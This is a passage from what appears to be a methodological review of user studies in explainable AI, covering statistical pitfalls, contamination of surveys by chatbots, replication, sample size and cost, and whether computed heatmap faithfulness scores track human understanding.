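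A statistical correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every analysis the researchers could have reported. Suppose some participants failed an attention question and others finished suspiciously fast. The team could exclude the first group, the second, both or neither, which gives four versions of every result. All four are defensible, and a team that picks one after seeing the data may believe it is the most sensible. Statisticians call this problem "forking paths".

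A small change in which data researchers include can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In their review of 220 papers, Peters and Carman tested whether quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples. With all the papers included, the link was not significant (p = 0.061). When they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, it was significant (p = 0.027), although its strength rose only from 0.17 to 0.21. They reported both results, so readers can see how small the difference is.

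The choice of outcome affected statistical significance in the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues. Useful explanations had a significant advantage over no explanations for the bonus (p = 0.036) but not for the average error (p = 0.073), even though both scores came from the same answers. The researchers reported both, but if they had reported only the bonus, the evidence would have looked stronger than it is.

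Their finding that people were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations is also less secure than it looks. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin, here half a point on a seven-point scale. Of the three ratings they tested, only satisfaction with the AI agent passed, with a p-value of 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would have required about 0.017. Participants did make fewer errors with useful explanations than with empty ones, and that result (p = 0.0025) would survive a similar correction.

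*Preregistration* limits this freedom. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan stating their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. Barile, Najafian and colleagues (2021) preregistered a study of restaurant recommendations in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*. They tested 11 hypotheses, so they lowered their significance threshold to 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. They later changed some of the hypotheses slightly and disclosed this, and anyone can compare the final version with the original plan.

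Preregistration can't make up for a poor control group or a meaningless questionnaire, and it is rare in this field. None of the 42 medical studies that Babakov and colleagues examined was preregistered. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of papers for ideas on improving financial decisions and finding almost no preregistration. Fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When he asked researchers for data and materials, about a fifth sent them within a day, but most never answered. His account is one reader's experience, not a systematic count, but it fits the medical evidence.

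### Careless and AI-written answers

Many user studies recruit people through websites that pay them a small sum for each task. Of the 206 papers Peters and Carman reviewed, 60 used Amazon Mechanical Turk and 19 used Prolific. They recommend Prolific over Mechanical Turk because a 2017 comparison found its participants more diverse, attentive and honest. That comparison predates chatbots that can complete a survey.

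People who answer at random usually make an effect look smaller. If a fifth of participants guess, a true gain of ten percentage points will appear as eight. Other careless participants tick "agree" all the way down the page, which inflates scores on questionnaires like the System Causability Scale.

Researchers usually screen out inattentive participants with attention questions. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of the 200 participants in their prediction experiment with the help of simple questions, such as what colour the sky is. Barile and colleagues lost only one of 400 participants, perhaps because they admitted only people who had completed at least ten earlier studies and had an approval rate of 90% or more.

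Passing such a check shows only that someone read the question. In the restaurant study, participants spent an average of about three minutes on the task, with no notable difference between those who saw no explanation, a basic one or a detailed one. Barile and colleagues take this as a sign that all the groups made a similar effort, but it could also mean that some people skipped the explanations.

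Excluding participants can also bias the results. If a long explanation makes careless participants more likely to fail an attention check or give up, those left in that group will be more careful than those in the control group and may do better for that reason alone. Researchers can look for this by reporting how many participants they lost from each group.

Attention questions offer little protection against AI. Any current language model can answer a question such as what colour the sky is, so these questions won't catch a program that fills in the whole survey or a participant who pastes the task into a chatbot.

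The resulting errors can also be worse than those from careless people, because a language model may use an explanation much better than a person would. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations improved people's predictions by 2 points but improved a strong language model's by about 15. Suppose a fifth of the supposed humans had secretly used a model like that. The measured gain would have been

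$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 15 = 4.6 \text{ points}$$

which is more than twice the real human gain. The two original figures came from somewhat different sets of questions, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that contamination can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it, and recruiting more people from the same source would not help.

Fluent written comments are no longer good evidence that a participant took the task seriously, because a chatbot can write them. A better check is to run part of the study under supervision, in a laboratory or on a video call, and compare the results with those from the online group. Researchers can also record when people paste text or answer implausibly fast, as long as they set the rules for excluding participants in advance.

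### Do the results repeat?

Repeating a study is the most direct way to check whether any of these problems produced its result. At the Dagstuhl seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised, Nava Tintarev said there had been few replications in explainable AI.

In a more organised effort called ReproHum, language-processing researchers repeat published human evaluations, following instructions from the organisers and the original researchers. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, people ranked a reference explanation and two model-generated ones by how well they covered the important points. The rankings differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same main conclusions.

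This is encouraging, but it is one study and one criterion, and the participants were only giving opinions.

Many evaluations are difficult to repeat. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Anya Belz and colleagues about human evaluation in language processing. In one, they say that missing information, unresponsive authors and flawed experiments made it impossible to assess how reproducible earlier evaluations were. In the other, they describe a "reproducibility crisis". Cooperation from the original researchers helps. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeats an evaluation of a tool for finding translation errors, thanks the original researchers for their assistance.

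The restaurant study by Barile and colleagues is one of the few replications of an explanation experiment. Participants read about four friends who had rated three restaurants from 1 to 5:

| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A recommendation system can combine these ratings in several ways. Adding them up favours B. The "least misery" rule picks A, the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest. The "most pleasure" rule picks C, which has the single highest rating, although three of the four friends gave it the lowest possible score.

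In 2019, Tran and colleagues reported that explaining some of these rules, including adding up, did the most to make people see a recommendation as fair and satisfying. But each participant judged several rules and rated the explanations, so an explanation could have scored well just because it came with a better restaurant.

Barile and colleagues separated the effect of the explanation from that of the rule used to choose the recommendation. They showed each of 399 people one recommendation with no explanation, a basic explanation or a detailed one, and asked about the recommendation itself. The rule made a large difference, and "most pleasure" scored worst on every measure. The explanations made no detectable difference to how fair (p = 0.71) or satisfying (p = 0.86) people thought the recommendation was.

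The original effect may therefore have come mostly from the restaurants. But the new study changed the question, the rating scale and the number of rules each person saw, so it can't show which change was responsible. The task was also very easy, because everyone could see the ratings and didn't need an explanation to notice that restaurant C was a poor choice for the group. Barile and colleagues accept that explanations might matter more in a complicated case.

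Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With friends like these, who needs explanations?*, found that the rule for combining ratings affected both how well people understood the recommendations and how well they thought they understood them. Comparing explanations would therefore be misleading if each one came with a different rule.

It is hard to know how well evidence from other fields applies to explanation studies. Collins cites a large project in psychology in which only 36% of the published results replicated, and thinks researchers studying people and AI now have the same bad habits. Too few explanation studies have been repeated to calculate a similar figure. The evidence from language processing probably applies best to studies in which people rate or rank written explanations, since the method is almost the same.

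Decision experiments are harder to compare because their results depend on a particular AI and the mistakes it makes. A team that repeats one with a newer model also changes the advice, the explanations and the error rate. Simulated systems, like the one in the food experiments, avoid this problem because another team can reuse the same mistakes. When the model is real, researchers can share it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) came with a commitment to release the model, dataset, code, study and tutorial videos, since the results could depend on any of them.

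Collins doubts that the field will ever have a replication crisis like psychology's, because rebuilding each team's software is too expensive. He expects practitioners to try ideas out and abandon the ones that don't work. That seems optimistic for explanations, because a hospital may never learn that a written explanation persuaded a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the doctors liked the written explanations best, so a hospital would probably have kept them.

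## How many participants does a study need, and what does it cost?

A study with too few participants can easily miss a useful explanation. Suppose a heatmap raises radiologists' accuracy by five percentage points, and individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points. If ten radiologists use the heatmap and ten others don't, the group without it will do better almost three times in ten by chance.

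*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, so they accept missing such an effect one time in five.

### Working out the sample size

Baer and colleagues planned their sample before they collected any data. They wanted to compare groups of people who predicted a simulated AI's outputs from more or less accurate heatmaps. For two groups of $n$ people, the smallest difference in average accuracy that a study can reliably detect is

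$$d_{\min} = (1.645 + 0.842) \times SD \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{2/n}$ gives the standard error, the typical chance variation in the difference between two group averages. In a one-tailed test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.645 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.842 standard errors above that threshold.

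The standard deviation has to be a guess at this stage. Baer and colleagues assumed that any accuracy from 35% to 95% was equally likely, which gives $0.60/\sqrt{12} = 0.173$. With 50 people per group, the formula gives

$$2.487 \times 0.173 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} \approx 0.086$$

or 8.6 percentage points.

The scores varied more than the researchers had assumed. With fully correct heatmaps, some people did very well and others stayed near chance, so the standard deviation was 0.237. In the group whose heatmaps were 85% correct, it was 0.179. With that much variation, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect rises to about 10 points. The observed difference between these two groups was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result was inconclusive. If the true difference was 6.6 points, the study had slightly less than a 50%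 chance of detecting it.

Turning the formula round gives the number of people that each group would have needed:

$$n = \frac{2.487^2 \times (0.237^2 + 0.179^2)}{0.066^2} \approx 125$$

A study needs four times as many participants to detect a difference half as large. Detecting a gain of two points, about what Hong and Roth found for GPT-4's explanations, would take about 1,360 people per group if scores varied this much.

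Asking each person more questions does little to reduce the number of participants needed. Each participant made 20 predictions in the test. Doubling that to 40 would lower the requirement from 125 people per group to about 109, because most of the variation came from differences between people rather than luck on individual questions.

Few researchers report a calculation like this. Peters and Carman found no power analysis in 111 of the 126 purely quantitative papers they reviewed. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that 81 of 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants. A sample that size can be enough to detect a large effect, or when each person tries every version, but two separate groups of under 50 would have been too small to detect even the 8.6-point difference in the example.

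### What participants cost

Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each, a total of £600 before the recruitment website's fees. Groups of 125 people would have added £900 to that total. The table compares their study with the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

| Task | Participants | Typical time | Pay each | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
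| Predict a simulated AI from heatmaps | 200 people online | 12 minutes | £3 | £600 |
| Predict an AI's judgement of a meal | 200 people online | 7 minutes | $2 | $400 |
| Judge the meal with the AI's help | 113 people online | 10 minutes | $5 | $565 |
| Read chest X-rays with an AI's help | 85 doctors and medical students | 1 hour | $38, doubled for the top 20% | about $3,900 |

The doctors and students cost far more per person than the people judging meals, mostly because they worked longer. Their basic pay was $38 an hour, compared with the equivalent of $30 for the meal judges. Fully qualified radiologists would probably expect more.

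It is hard to say how much more experts cost, because researchers seldom publish what they pay them. Babakov and colleagues found that 38 of 42 medical studies did not discuss payment. Of the other four, two used volunteers, one offered co-authorship and only one reported the amount paid.

Experts' time adds up even in a small study. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians each spent about an hour and a half on ten cases. For each case, they wrote their own explanation of the diagnosis, then rated three computer-generated ones on four statements. This produced 960 ratings, all of them opinions, and took about 12 hours of physicians' time, which would cost about $460 at $38 an hour.

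### When there are not enough experts

Sometimes the number of available experts limits the sample, whatever the budget. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations with professional fraud analysts at an online retailer, and only three were available. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. One condition showed only the transaction data, one added the model's risk score, and the other five each added one of three real explanations or one of two placebos.

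At the average time per transaction, the 3,500 reviews come to about 61 hours. That total probably includes an assumed ten minutes for each case passed to a senior analyst, and without those minutes it is about 45 hours. Even 61 hours would cost only about $2,300 at $38 an hour, so the shortage of analysts limited the study more than their pay did.

The real explanations made the analysts slower on average and did not detectably improve their decisions. Wrong decisions lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the risk score alone, 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations, and 9.0% with explanations that listed random features.

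Thousands of transactions can show precisely how these three analysts respond, but not how others would. The experiment was also less sensitive because only about 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, which left about 75 frauds per condition. With so few, the smallest reliably detectable change in the share of frauds caught is about 20 points, even if every transaction counts as independent. That share fell from 49% with the score alone to 38% with one of the explanations, and the difference was not significant. Making half the transactions fraudulent would have lowered the detectable change to about 11 points, but it might also have changed how suspicious the analysts were.

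*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested whether heatmaps helped workers at a Siemens plant find faulty circuit boards. Shift size limited the sample: no more than 56 people worked on one shift, and 48 remained after exclusions. Workers scored 7.7 points higher with a quality score and a heatmap than with the score alone. The standard error was about 2.2 points, so the study could reliably detect a gain of 5.4 points or more. It would probably have missed a gain of three points, which would still have been valuable to the factory.

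In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists had 35 minutes to look for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 4.7 points, just above the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect (4.5 points). The gain came from accepting correct advice more often, although the radiologists also overruled wrong advice slightly less often (51% with heatmaps, 58% without). These results are more favourable than those of most decision experiments described earlier, but neither experiment had a placebo heatmap.

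### The costs that pay leaves out

Kayser and colleagues' $3,900 covered only the final stage of a long project. They ran four pilot studies, from which they calculated that they needed about 80 participants, and built their own website for the experiment. They screened 223 candidates for the right level of skill, using a form that included three test X-rays. Three experienced radiologists also assessed 160 cases, rating the AI's finding, the heatmap, the written reason, and the heatmap and reason together. At an assumed two minutes per case, that took 16 hours of specialists' time, and the experiment used only half of the cases.

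They also needed ethics approval, as did Baer and colleagues, who then had two people code 200 written answers by hand. Finding experts can take much longer than the experiment. The factory workers did their task over ten days in summer 2021, and the radiologists did theirs in February and March 2024.

For studies with lay people, the researchers' time is likely to be the largest cost. If one researcher spent three months, or 450 hours, on the two food experiments at $40 an hour, that time would cost $18,000, while the participants received $965 in total. Doubling both samples would raise the overall cost by only about 5%. Under assumptions like these, a small online sample saves little money and risks wasting what was spent on the researcher's time.

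### Scaling up

Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix of tasks and methods would multiply these costs. With ten tasks and ten methods, a version for lay people would need 100 comparisons. If each comparison used two groups of 125 people at $5 per person, the matrix would need 25,000 participants and cost $125,000.

A version for clinicians could have each person try several methods. Kayser and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation and a control in one experiment, so testing ten methods would take four experiments per task, or 40 in all. At the same pay, these would cost about $155,000, which a large research grant could cover. But they would also need 3,400 clinicians and 640 hours of specialists' time to check the cases. At 450 hours per experiment, the researchers' work would take 18,000 hours, or about ten years for one person.

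Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that 12,700 people took part in user studies in the explainable AI programme funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. That would fill only about half of the lay matrix. About 10,800 participants worked through a study by themselves, often online, while researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. If each guided session took an hour, supervising these sessions took more than a year of full-time work.

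Labelling the internal features of a language model by hand takes even more work. If a person needs five minutes to read a feature's top examples and write a label, a million features would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work. At $17 an hour, roughly what people earned for predicting the food AI's output, this would cost $1.4 million. Checking each feature on four collections of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT, would take about four times as long.

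Testing a labelling method takes much less time than labelling every feature. Checking the labels of 400 randomly chosen features would be enough to estimate the share that are right to within about five percentage points. At five minutes per feature, this would take 33 hours.

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), most crowd tests show people only the inputs that activate a neuron strongly, partly because that is cheaper. These tests can miss labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron in an image model responds to dogs but not to other animals. The label "animals" would still pass perfectly, because every picture that activates the neuron contains an animal. To catch the mistake, people would also have to see pictures of cats and horses that don't activate the neuron.

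Choosing those extra pictures at random is wasteful because most contain no animals. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) presents a method that picks the most informative inputs more often, then corrects the score for the uneven sampling. This cut the cost to about one-thirtieth of that of picking inputs evenly. A statistical method for combining several people's unreliable ratings cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

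### Ways to economise

**Testing each person in every condition** is one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of participants, because it removes much of the variation between people. If a person's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, 25 people can detect the same 8.6-point difference that Baer and colleagues planned to detect with two groups of 50. But people carry what they learn in one condition into the next. Kayser and colleagues randomised the order and imposed three-minute breaks, but participants still became faster as they went on. The design would have suited Baer and colleagues' study badly, because participants who worked out the pattern from correct heatmaps could have used it again with poor ones.

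**Sequential stopping** means analysing the data at planned points and ending the study early if the answer is clear. The gap between Baer and colleagues' best and worst groups was 16.5 points, which would probably have been clear after 25 people per group. They could then have spent the remaining money on the comparison that turned out inconclusive. Researchers have to fix the stopping rule in advance and use a stricter threshold, because testing halfway and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. A common correction requires a p-value below about 0.029 both times. The study then needs a somewhat larger maximum sample, and studies that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect.

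**Piloting without explanations** shows how hard the task is and how much scores vary. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier study with the same three fraud analysts, began with 200 transactions without the model's score and 200 with it. From the results, the researchers calculated that 300 transactions per explanation method would detect a 15-point difference with 90% power. A pilot like this can reveal that a task is too easy. Turek concludes from the DARPA studies that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.

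However, scores may vary more once people have explanations. In Baer and colleagues' least accurate condition, where the heatmaps were little help, the standard deviation was only 0.125. A team that planned its sample from a group like that would have expected to detect a difference of about six points with 50 people per group, but the standard deviation was almost twice as large with fully correct heatmaps.

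**Sharing a test platform** spreads the cost of building it. Kayser and colleagues released their website for others to use, and Baer and colleagues released the code that generates their curves and heatmaps. But every later study then inherits the platform's design choices. The two fraud studies used the same retailer, model and analysts, but the first had an artificial 50% fraud rate and counted every mistake equally. In that study, analysts were less accurate with the risk score than without it, and explanations recovered much of the loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate and weighted mistakes by their cost, among other changes. In their study, the score improved accuracy and explanations added nothing. If ten teams had reused the first design, they might have got consistent results that were still a poor guide to the analysts' real work.

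**Recruiting lay people** works best when the task needs little specialist knowledge. In a repeat of the factory experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, heatmaps improved accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. A misplaced component is fairly easy to see once a heatmap points to it. The researchers did not repeat the X-ray experiment with lay people, who would be a much riskier substitute there because they may not recognise a chest drain when a heatmap highlights it.

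## Do computed quality scores track human understanding?

A program can cheaply score thousands of heatmaps overnight. If those scores predicted which heatmaps help people, researchers could skip many user studies. Most of these scores estimate faithfulness, and researchers usually assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better.

### Two ways to score a heatmap

A deletion score tests whether the model depends on what the heatmap highlights. A program removes parts of the input one at a time, starting with the part the heatmap ranks as most important, and runs the model again after each removal. If the ranking is right, the model's output should fall early.

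Suppose the X-ray model gives a film a score of 0.90, and we divide the film into three patches: the chest drain, the edge of the lung and the heart. Heatmap A ranks them in that order. Heatmap B ranks the lung edge first, then the heart, then the drain.

| Patches removed | Model's output, heatmap A | Model's output, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.10 |
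| Average | **0.18** | 0.58 |

A lower score is better, so heatmap A ranks first, which is correct because this model relies on the drain. For an insertion score, higher is better. The program starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap makes the output rise early.

Some researchers also remove the patches in the opposite order, least important first, and take the average difference between the two sets of outputs:

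$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\right)$$

This degradation score runs from −1 to 1. If the output is 0.88 after removing the heart, 0.80 after also removing the lung edge, and 0.10 after also removing the drain, heatmap A scores (0.58 + 0.65 + 0)/3, or 0.41.

"Removing" a patch usually means painting it black or filling it with noise. The altered film may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the classifier's output. Researchers can retrain the classifier after each removal, but they are then testing a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

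An overlap score compares the highlighted region with the region that should matter. Experts' outlines are a poor guide to what a model uses, so researchers often create artificial data in which they have planted the answer. Suppose a curve has 150 points and the two classes differ only within a stretch of 30. A heatmap highlights 30 points, and 21 of them fall inside that stretch, so its precision is 0.70. Highlighting points at random would give 0.20 on average. Adjusted for chance, the score is

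$$\frac{0.70 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.625$$

In practice, researchers usually repeat the calculation with stricter and looser cut-offs for what counts as highlighted, and combine the results.

Overlap and deletion scores can conflict for the same heatmap. For example, curves in one class might contain a small bump and curves in the other a bump twice as tall. A network could learn to detect only the tall bump and put every other curve in the small-bump class. A heatmap that marks the small bump exactly would get a perfect overlap score. But its deletion score would be poor, because a curve with the small bump deleted still has no tall bump, and the network's output would hardly change.

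*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tested differences between classes on eight artificial datasets. In seven of them, the heatmaps located the planted feature better in the class where it was taller or longer. The degradation score often contradicted this result and correlated only weakly with the localization score. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) traces such differences between classes to biases the classifiers have learned, which suggests that a deletion score partly measures those biases rather than the quality of the heatmap.

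Scores of the same kind can also disagree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found that most faithfulness scores ranked the explanation methods similarly, but two did not correlate with any of the others.

### Comparing the scores with what people can do

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people images with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Most participants also saw either a heatmap or three similar training images. For images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers correlated people's accuracy with three measures of how well the heatmap overlapped with boxes that annotators had drawn around the object. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday objects and animals, the correlations were between 0.15 and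 0.22, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. With a second heatmap method, and with both methods on dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Some of these figures may be too low, because as few as two people judged some combinations of image and heatmap, and noisy data hides part of any real relationship. But another result suggests that the heatmaps made little difference. One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. On the everyday images, some of them altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people with Grad-CAM and 72.4% for people with no heatmap. Participants could see the picture, so they could often check the label for themselves.

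Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's outputs, which is closer to a test of understanding. They recruited 1,150 people and compared six heatmap methods on three tasks. Participants studied the classifier's outputs, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs for new images shown without heatmaps. The researchers defined a method's usefulness as people's accuracy after training with it, divided by accuracy after training without explanations.

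In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background. After 15 training examples, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its outputs correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Heatmaps also helped in the task with leaves from two plant families, but none of the six methods helped in the task with two species of fox.

Deletion scores did not explain this pattern. The heatmaps for the foxes scored about as well as the others, and in the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. With only six methods per task, this hint of a negative relationship is weak evidence that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show *where* the features a model uses are, but not *what* those features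 are. A heatmap can correctly mark a fox's ears without showing whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared computed scores, performance and ratings in one experiment. The 166 participants, all graduates in computing or communications technology, each saw heatmaps from one of three methods. For each of 12 kinds of object, they estimated how often the classifier was right and judged which of six further images it would classify correctly.

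| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of heatmap inside the object's box | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (points) | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | **37%** | 39% | 40% |

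Guided backpropagation ranked first on four of the seven computed scores, including the deletion and box scores in the table. People did best with Grad-CAM, although its advantage over guided backpropagation on single images was not significant. Satisfaction and trust did not differ detectably between the groups.

The researchers also checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates for objects whose heatmaps had better scores. Of the 21 relationships they tested, 12 were statistically significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction, and the other seven were in the opposite direction. The significant results deserve little weight because the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between objects, and there were only 12 objects. If two or three objects happened to be easy to judge and also had unusual scores, the same coincidence would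 have appeared in every participant's estimates.

Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. That choice would be risky because the method failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights, which showed that its heatmaps barely depend on what the model has learned. This makes it hard to take a good deletion score as proof of faithfulness.

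### Why comparing methods can't isolate faithfulness

The heatmaps compared in these studies differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured blobs, guided backpropagation produces thin outlines, and LIME cuts the image into pieces. Kares and colleagues also displayed Grad-CAM over the original photograph, LIME over a faint copy, and guided backpropagation with no photograph behind it, as is usual for each method. The original appeared above every heatmap, but people who saw Grad-CAM didn't have to match the two pictures in their heads, which could explain why they performed better.

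To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the appearance of the heatmaps constant and change only their accuracy. A larger sample would not be enough. Changing only the accuracy requires knowing the correct heatmap, which nobody knows for a real neural network.

### An experiment that changed only correctness

Baer and colleagues solved this by simulating the AI in their experiment with 200 people. Each curve had 200 points and rose and fell at random. The researchers added a peak to curves in class A and a valley to curves in class B, each 30 points long and in a random place. The curves already had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the added one without help.

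The heatmap highlighted a stretch of the curve. In one group, it covered the true region exactly, apart from added noise. In the other three groups, the researchers slid it sideways until it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%, keeping its colours and smoothness the same. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the class, because people still had to notice whether the highlighted stretch went up or down. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

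| Overlap with the true region | People | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

This result is the best evidence that a computed property of an explanation, in this case its correctness, can affect understanding. But equal drops in correctness did not have equal effects. Lowering it from 85% to 70% significantly reduced accuracy, while lowering it from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%.

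There may be no threshold. At 70% overlap, people were already close to guessing, so they had little accuracy left to lose. The researchers ruled out a further drop of 10 percentage points, but that would have taken the group well below chance. A steady loss of about seven points per step, stopping at chance, would give accuracies of roughly 0.69, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.50, close to what they found.

Either way, a developer could raise a method's overlap from 55% to 70% and report a much better score without helping people do this task.

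The 51 people who saw perfect heatmaps were also split in a way the averages don't show. Twenty-three of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time, while many of the others stayed near chance. Among people who saw heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

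Only 12 of the 23 participants who predicted accurately described the right rule. Nine described a different one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to describe it, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. Six people who saw perfect heatmaps described the highlighting but not the curve, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for, a problem that a correctness score can't detect.

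Ratings were a poor substitute for the prediction test. Participants rated how much they agreed with five statements, such as that they understood how the AI worked. Averaged across the four groups, no rating correlated with accuracy above 0.24, although the ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83. The correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 with perfect heatmaps and mostly near zero in the other groups. At 55% overlap, average accuracy was barely above chance, but 37% of participants still agreed that they understood the AI.

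The experiment is limited because it used a simulated AI instead of a real model. The simulated AI always followed the rule that defined the classes, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. This isn't true of the X-ray model, where a heatmap that highlights the drain correctly shows what the model relied on but doesn't show signs of the disease. Real heatmaps may also have errors other than a sideways shift, such as scattered noise. Overlap was the only score used, so the results don't show whether a better deletion score would help people.

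The study also had no group without an explanation, so accuracy near 0.5 could mean either that the worst heatmaps gave people no information or that they distracted people from a pattern some would have found unaided. If people without heatmaps had scored 0.60, for example, the heatmaps with 55% overlap would have lowered accuracy.

### The case for testing the explanation first

A faithfulness score can be useful even if it is only weakly related to human performance, because it measures how well an explanation reflects the model's computation, which participants can't see. A user study may fail to reveal that a heatmap has no connection to that computation, as with the heatmaps that ignored the classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

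*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) shows that a test without human participants can reveal a misleading explanation. In the study, reviews were given random labels, then every "a", "an" and "the" was changed to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only these words could reveal the label. A model learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it must have been using them. A common explanation for such models displays their attention weights, numbers that set how much each word contributes at one stage of the computation. If the weights were a good guide to what mattered, these words should have received nearly all the attention. They received 8.6%, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

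After a result like that, there is little point in asking people whether the display helps them understand the model. Some might say yes, and a few might predict the model's behaviour better because the display made them read more carefully.

Researchers also should not adjust a faithfulness score until it agrees with people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals, such as which features of a mushroom would have to change for a model to call it edible. Seven computed scores, including the number of features changed, correlated weakly with the ratings, and combining the scores did not reliably help. However, with at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues want scores that are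 more directly grounded in human perception, which is sensible for measuring how clear an explanation is. A faithfulness score designed that way would reward explanations for being plausible, whether or not they reflect how the model works.

### Deciding what counts as correct

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think the trouble starts earlier, because researchers seldom define what a correct explanation would be. In their simplest example, a model has to work out $y$ from two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where

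$$x_1 = y - x_2$$

and $x_2$ has no statistical relationship with $y$. The best model adds the two features and gets $y$ exactly. It needs $x_2$ only to cancel the unwanted part of $x_1$. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor.

Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is unrelated to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to identify an unusually high reading. An explanation that gives age high importance could lead a doctor to conclude wrongly that older people are more likely to have the disease.

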